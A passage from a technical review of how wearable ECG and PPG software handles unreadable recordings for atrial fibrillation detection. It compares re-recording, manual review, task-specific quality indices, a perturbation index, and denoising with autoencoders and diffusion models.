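The simplest response is to record again. In the ablation trial, patients made another recording on the same day after 89% of unclassified results, and 69% of the repeats received a rhythm label. Repeating works well if the cause was a loose grip or a moving arm, but less well if the heart rate stays above the device's limit. A short episode may also end before the next attempt, so a normal repeat does not prove that the rejected recording was normal.

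Specialists can often read recordings that software cannot interpret. *Atrial Fibrillation and Atrial Flutter Detection Using Deep Learning* cites a study of an ECG watch strap whose software could not interpret 57 of 169 recordings. Specialists read those 57 with 100% sensitivity and 80% specificity for AF. Manual review is practical for single recordings but not for continuous ones. If a filter rejects 20% of a 14-day recording in 10-second windows, checking the roughly 24,000 rejected windows for 5 seconds each would take about 34 hours. A clinic could instead review a random sample, or the rejected stretches where the software found AF on either side.

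As with bedside alarms, a second sensor can help if it does not fail at the same time as the first. Poor circulation in a cold hand, for example, weakens a PPG but not the heart's electrical signal. The Apple Watch uses its sensors in sequence, checking the pulse in the background and prompting the wearer to record an ECG if five of six readings suggest AF.

If none of these options is available, the software should report the segment as unreadable and give the reason, because "too much movement" calls for a different response from "heart rate out of range". A report on AF burden should also state how much time is missing. In the earlier example of AF while awake, the filter kept 1 hour of AF and rejected 8.4 hours of signal. Without assumptions about the rejected time, the burden could be anywhere from 4% to 39%.

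The most dangerous choice is to treat the absence of a warning as a normal result. A screen that reads "no AF detected" looks the same whether the software analysed the whole day or rejected most of it. Of the 100 patients in AF who used the Withings watch, the software wrongly classified 3 as normal and labelled another 20 "Noise" or "Other". A clinic that assumed every patient without an AF warning was normal would miss 23 patients instead of 3.

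## Alternatives to a general quality filter: task-specific indices and denoising

A general quality index gives a recording the same score whatever it will be used for, but how good the recording needs to be depends on the task, the model and the measure of success. Muscle noise that hides the P waves does more harm to a network that uses the waveform than to an AF detector that uses only RR intervals. An R peak marked 30 milliseconds late counts as correct under a tolerance of 150 milliseconds but not under one of 20.

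For AF detection from a PPG, which depends on irregular pulse timing, *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) recommends checking the quality of the intervals between pulses before measuring their irregularity.

Some researchers have therefore built quality indices based on the errors of a particular model. Others try to remove the noise so that they don't have to discard any data.

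### Labels based on heart-rate errors

Syversen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Task-Specific Signal Quality Assessment*, replaced human opinion with a test of whether software could measure the heart rate. They labelled each 10-second ECG segment as follows:

1. Filter the segment to 0.5–150 Hz and find the beats with NeuroKit2, a widely used open-source detector.
2. Compare the detected beats with the true ones. If fewer than half lie within 50 milliseconds of a true beat, label the segment noisy.
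3. Otherwise, calculate the heart rate from both sets of beats. If the two rates differ by no more than 10%, label the segment clean. If they differ by more, label it noisy.

Step 2 identifies heart rates that are correct only by chance. If noise hides 7 of 12 real beats and adds 7 false ones, the rate is still correct, but most of the detected beats are false.

These labels require the true beat positions, which are hard to obtain for noisy recordings. The team therefore trained a neural network first on about 72,500 artificial ECGs, whose beat positions were known, and then on real recordings and ECGs with added noise. The trained network can assess a new segment without the true beat positions.

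On 416 dry-electrode segments from a separate collection, the network reached an accuracy of 0.81 and an F1 score of 0.80. The published precision (0.81) and recall (0.87) fit that accuracy only if "noisy" is the positive class. In that case, the network rejected 87% of the noisy segments and about a quarter of the clean ones, and nearly a fifth of the segments it accepted were noisy.

The network seemed to rely heavily on the height of the R peaks. It tended to reject segments with small R peaks and a drifting baseline, even when NeuroKit2 had found the beats correctly. It accepted some segments with tall R peaks and fast noise, even though NeuroKit2 had failed on them.

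Syversen and colleagues left a comparison of their index with general ones to future work, and they did not report the heart-rate error on the accepted segments. Their results show that a network can learn labels of this kind, but not that it filters heart-rate data better than a general index would.

A "clean" label is valid only for the task used to define it. At a steady 75 beats per minute, one false beat in a 10-second segment raises the measured rate to about 81, an error of 8%, so the segment still counts as clean. But the false beat also creates two wrong RR intervals, which could mislead an AF detector. To filter data for AF detection, a team would have to relabel the segments using the AF detector's errors and retrain the network.

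Other researchers have used similar definitions. *Introduction to electrocardiogram signal quality assessment and estimated accuracy for textile electrodes* (2025) describes an index that sorts segments into four classes by the estimated accuracy of their RR intervals instead of by visible noise. *Learning to Assess Heartbeat Observability for mmWave Heart-Rate Sensing* (2026) applies the idea to contactless heartbeat measurement by radar. The researchers tested whether the accepted measurements gave accurate heart rates with several calculation methods, which is useful because an index built around one method may not suit another.

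### The perturbation index

Haidamous and Hoog Antink designed an index that needs no labels to compute. They assume that a little extra noise changes a model's output more on a poor segment than on a good one. Their perturbation index measures this as follows:

1. Run the model on the segment and store its output.
2. Generate random noise and pass it through a band-pass filter, so that it contains only frequencies between two cut-offs.
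3. Scale the noise to an SNR of 25 dB, which makes its amplitude about 6% of the signal's. Then limit the change at each sample to about 32% of the signal's value there (10 dB), so that the noise cannot wipe out a few important samples.
4. Add the noise, run the model again and compare the new output with the stored one, using the performance metric that matters for the task.
5. Repeat with other cut-offs, using a search algorithm to look for the noise that changes the output most. The lowest agreement found is the index.

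In symbols:

index = minimum over permitted noise of h(f(segment + noise), f(segment))

Here f is the model and h is the metric. For R-peak detection, h is the F1 score between the peaks found before and after adding noise. For AF classification, h is 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes, so the index is 0 if any of the noises tried changes the label.

The best noise level depends on the task. In a further test, the index worked best at 10 dB for R-peak detection, 30 dB for detecting AF from an ECG and 35 dB for detecting it from a PPG. R peaks are robust, so only strong noise reveals which segments are fragile. P waves are small, so much weaker noise can disturb them.

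### How well the index separates right from wrong

Haidamous and Hoog Antink propose two requirements for a task-specific index. One is monotonicity, which means that the model's average performance should rise with every increase in the index. The other is a large separation margin:

separation margin = average performance on accepted segments − average performance on rejected segments

They report the margin at the threshold where it is largest. A margin of zero means the filter does no better than discarding segments at random.

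They compared the index with two alternatives they had trained on labelled data to predict the model's performance. One used conventional quality features, such as kurtosis and agreement between beat detectors. The other was a neural network that took the waveform as input.

| Task | Margin, quality features | Margin, neural network | Margin, perturbation index |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-peak detection, chest-strap ECG | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.185 |
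| AF classification, ECG | 0.023 | 0.086 | 0.369 |
| AF classification, PPG | −0.038 | 0.108 | 0.225 |

The perturbation index had the largest margin on every task and was the only one of the three to rise steadily with R-peak performance. The feature-based index tended to fall as performance rose, with a rank correlation of −0.41.

For AF classification from the ECG, the model was right on 98.1% of accepted segments and 61.2% of rejected ones. The filter discarded about 1.6 correct classifications for each error it prevented (0.612/0.388). Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does.

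For the PPG, the model was right on 78.5% of accepted segments and 56.0% of rejected ones. In this collection, 24% of the recordings showed AF, so a program that never reported AF would have been right on 76% of them. The filter removed segments on which the model did worse, but the model's output on the accepted segments was still too unreliable to use.

The study also does not report coverage, which can't be inferred from a large margin. For R-peak detection, the threshold only had to leave five segments on each side, so a large margin could come from rejecting as few as five very bad segments.

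The comparison also gave the perturbation index an advantage. The other methods were trained on other datasets, one of them recorded from healthy volunteers, and may have transferred poorly, whereas the perturbation index could be computed by running the model itself on every test segment. The model's own uncertainty would have been a fairer comparison, since a small amount of noise most easily reverses a decision whose score is already close to the threshold. Conformal prediction withholds many of the same decisions and needs only one run of the model.

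### Stable but wrong

The lowest-rated ECG in the R-peak test had clear R peaks that a person would find easily. But the detector also marked T waves and stretches between beats as R peaks, and its F1 score on that segment was only 0.62. The low rating correctly indicated poor output, but the errors came from the detector, so a different detector might have helped, while asking the patient to record again would not have.

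The index can also accept wrong decisions, which is more dangerous. It compares the model's output only with the same model's earlier output, so a model that is consistently wrong gets a high score. The PPG network that Sološenko and colleagues tested missed 60% of AF under severe sensor displacement, mostly with high confidence. A little more noise would probably not have changed many of those decisions, so the index would have accepted them. It would also accept errors from a network that has learned a shortcut such as mains hum, if the added noise leaves the hum detectable.

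A lost signal can also pass the quality check. The SNR limit sets the allowed noise relative to the recording's power, which is zero for a perfectly flat trace. With no noise allowed, an AF classifier's output cannot change, so the index is a perfect 1. A monitor would need a separate check for flat lines.

Computation is another obstacle. With the published settings, the search tries up to ten noisy versions of each segment, so the model runs up to 11 times instead of once. A 14-day recording contains 120,960 ten-second windows, which would require up to about 1.3 million runs. That may be acceptable for a small peak detector on a server, but it is probably too much for a large network on a watch.

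The index also doesn't remove the need for labelled data altogether. For R-peak detection, someone has to choose a threshold, which Haidamous and Hoog Antink acknowledge may require labels. For AF classification, the index is already 0 or 1, but the permitted noise level acts as a threshold because stronger noise reverses more decisions. Haidamous and Hoog Antink offer no mathematical guarantee that the index will meet their two requirements on new data.

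### Denoising instead of discarding

A denoiser estimates the clean signal from the noisy one, so the model can analyse every segment. Developers usually train it on pairs of a clean ECG and the same ECG with added noise, adjusting the network until its output is close to the clean version. They often judge the denoiser by that closeness too, but a trace can be closer to the clean ECG on average and still be worse for diagnosis if the remaining errors fall on the P waves.

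Breeding-Allison and Walleser (2026), in *Enhancing AI-Based ECG Delineation with Deep Learning Denoising Techniques*, tested denoising on ECGs from dogs, which are noisy because dogs are restless. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a signal and rebuilds it, on clean ECGs to which they had added artificial noise. They then measured how it affected delineation, the task of finding the start, peak and end of each P wave, QRS complex and T wave.

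In the main example, noise caused 187 delineation errors in a ten-second ECG (one wave can count as several errors). A classical filter made the trace smoother but raised the total to 306. The autoencoder left a rougher trace but lowered the total to 110.

That example flatters the autoencoder, because the filter in it was the worst of the nine they tested. The averages over 5,000 ECGs are closer:

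| Treatment | Errors added to clean ECGs | Errors on ECGs with four types of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 18.7 | 43.1 |
| Classical filter with the fewest errors | 27.5 | 47.3 |
| Classical filter with the smallest squared error | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| Classical filter in the example | 198.1 | 242.3 |

The third row is the best evidence against judging a denoiser by how close its output is to the clean ECG. The filter in that row came closer than the autoencoder but led to far more delineation errors. The autoencoder resulted in only slightly fewer errors than the best classical filter, and with all four types of noise the medians are almost equal, at 33 and 34.

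The first column shows that denoising every ECG adds errors to clean ones. The study gives no average for untreated noisy ECGs, so it is unclear how much denoising helped beyond the single example. Results could also differ with human ECGs and recorded noise.

### Diffusion models

During training, a diffusion model learns to predict the random noise that developers add to clean ECGs in increasing amounts, so that the noise can be subtracted. To denoise a recording, the model starts from pure random noise and removes a little at each of many steps, using the noisy ECG as a guide. Because the starting point is random, two runs on the same recording give different results.

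In *TFCDiff*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) averaged ten such runs. They tested the method on ten-second human ECGs mixed with recorded baseline wander, muscle noise and electrode motion artifact. They then used software to look for the peak of each wave in the output and in the clean versions, and compared the two sets of peaks.

| Signal | F1 for P waves | F1 for R peaks | F1 for T waves | Average timing error for T waves |
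|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 88.6% | 91.1% | 69.7% | 289 ms |
| Denoised by DeepFilter, an older network | 86.3% | 93.0% | 64.9% | 347 ms |
| Denoised by TFCDiff | 94.7% | 98.6% | 90.2% | 104 ms |

TFCDiff improved the detection of every type of wave. DeepFilter made R peaks easier to find but P waves and T waves harder to find, a problem that a developer who checked only heart rate would have missed. Even with TFCDiff, T waves were misplaced by 104 milliseconds on average, which is too much for measuring the time the ventricles take to recover.

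The team also ran a diagnostic classifier on real recordings from a single-lead wearable. Its F1 score was higher after denoising, but the main article doesn't give the size of the gain. Li and colleagues found the results unsatisfactory under intense muscle noise, which is a serious limitation for a wearable. This is probably because the noise resembles the ECG too closely.

### Whether denoising improves diagnosis

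Morel, Ruipérez-Campillo and colleagues (2026) tested a different type of denoiser in more detail in *DR-net-Mamba*. They added four kinds of noise to twelve-lead ECGs, for a combined SNR of about −1.5 dB, and had a network classify the noisy ECGs into 44 diagnostic categories.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ECGs | Clean ECGs | 0.925 |
| Clean ECGs | Noisy ECGs | 0.879 |
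| Clean ECGs | Noisy ECGs after denoising | 0.909 |
| Noisy ECGs | Noisy ECGs | 0.923 |

Denoising recovered about two thirds of the loss. Training the classifier on noisy ECGs recovered almost all of it, without a denoiser. Morel and colleagues point out that this classifier was trained and tested on the same kind of noise, and that developers would have to retrain it for every new task. A denoiser can serve several existing classifiers, so it is most useful to a hospital that can't retrain the model it has bought.

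Noise increased the number of positive diagnoses from one of the two classifiers, whereas it reduced them in many AF networks. That classifier's average sensitivity rose from 0.815 to 0.852, while its specificity fell from 0.863 to 0.697. The best version of the denoiser brought sensitivity to 0.808 and specificity to 0.839. In 1,000 decisions where the diagnosis was absent, false positives would rise from 137 to 303 with noise and fall to 161 after denoising.

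On the other classifier, several denoisers raised the AUC, which measures ranking, but did not improve the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, compared with the noisy ECGs. A clinic that acts on the predicted probability might therefore gain nothing from denoising.

These tests used heavy added noise. Bindra and Panwar (2026), in *Model Capacity and the Limits of Reconstruction Metrics*, took clinical ECGs as recorded, denoised them, and trained and tested each classifier on the denoised versions.

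| Collection | Classifier | Score without denoising | Change with denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | Measured features | AUC 0.867 | +0.009 |
| CPSC2018 | Measured features | AUC 0.906 | +0.003 (not significant) |
| 2017 competition | Measured features | F1 0.676 | +0.021 |
| PTB-XL | Neural network | AUC 0.931 | −0.002 (not significant) |

Denoising produced small gains, and only for classifiers that depend on measured features, which noise can easily corrupt. On PTB-XL, replacing the feature-based classifier with a neural network improved the AUC about seven times as much as denoising did. A denoiser can't help much when most recordings are already readable, and it can do harm. One very small denoiser, with 1,048 weights, lowered the F1 score on the competition data by 0.025.

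Denoising may help people more than it helps neural networks. In 2024, *Development and Validation of a Real-Time Service Model for Noise Removal* reported that medical professionals classifying arrhythmias on recordings from a wearable patch had an F1 score of 74.5% without noise removal and 91.6% with it. Most of the gain was in precision, which rose from 67.9% to 92.8%, so noise had mainly led them to report arrhythmias that were not there. But *From wrist to heart*, a review of wearable ECGs, notes that most studies of preprocessing measure the signal instead of clinical results. It is still uncertain whether denoising reduces false alerts or the time spent reviewing them.

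### How a denoiser can remove or invent a sign of disease

When noise completely hides part of a heartbeat, a denoiser cannot recover that part from the recording. It fills the gap with what was typical in its training data, so the result may omit an unusual feature caused by the patient's illness.

Suppose noise covers the place where a P wave would be. Among the training ECGs that look the same around it, 80% have a P wave 0.1 millivolts tall and 20% have none because the patient is in AF. Many denoisers, including that of Morel and colleagues, learn by minimising the squared error. The output with the smallest expected squared error is the average:

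0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08 millivolts

The denoiser therefore outputs a slightly flattened P wave for every patient. In a patient with AF, that P wave is a false sign of normal rhythm, and a network that relies on P waves may miss the diagnosis.

An ideal diffusion model would instead draw a full P wave in about 80% of runs and none in the rest. Each result would look like a real ECG, but some would be wrong. Averaging ten runs, as Li and colleagues do, produces the flattened P wave again. It also hides the disagreement between runs, which would be a useful warning that the recording does not show whether a P wave was present.

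There is some evidence for both kinds of error. TFCDiff preserved the irregular baseline of AF in moderate noise, but extreme noise still distorted the fine fibrillatory waves that replace the P waves. Some rival denoisers produced false peaks. Morel and colleagues warn that their denoiser can over-smooth sharp features such as the QRS complex. The denoiser's central layers work in steps of about 56 milliseconds, roughly as long as the interval that doctors measure within the QRS complex to diagnose some conduction disorders.

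A denoiser might also distort clean recordings. If it was trained mostly on normal ECGs, it could make an abnormal heartbeat look more normal.

A denoiser is most likely to invent features when its input is poor. *Vib2ECG* (2026) describes a network that reconstructs an ECG from chest vibrations. The network produced far fewer false heartbeats when the vibration signal was good enough to show when the heart contracted. A denoiser's output is therefore least trustworthy on the worst recordings, which need denoising most.

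A quality filter placed after the denoiser would not catch these errors, because an invented heartbeat can be smooth, regular and similar to its neighbours. The software should therefore compute the quality index on the original recording. It can also run the diagnostic model on both the original and the denoised recording, and send the segment to a person if the results differ. If a diagnosis rests on a P wave that appears only after denoising, the reader needs to see the original trace as well.
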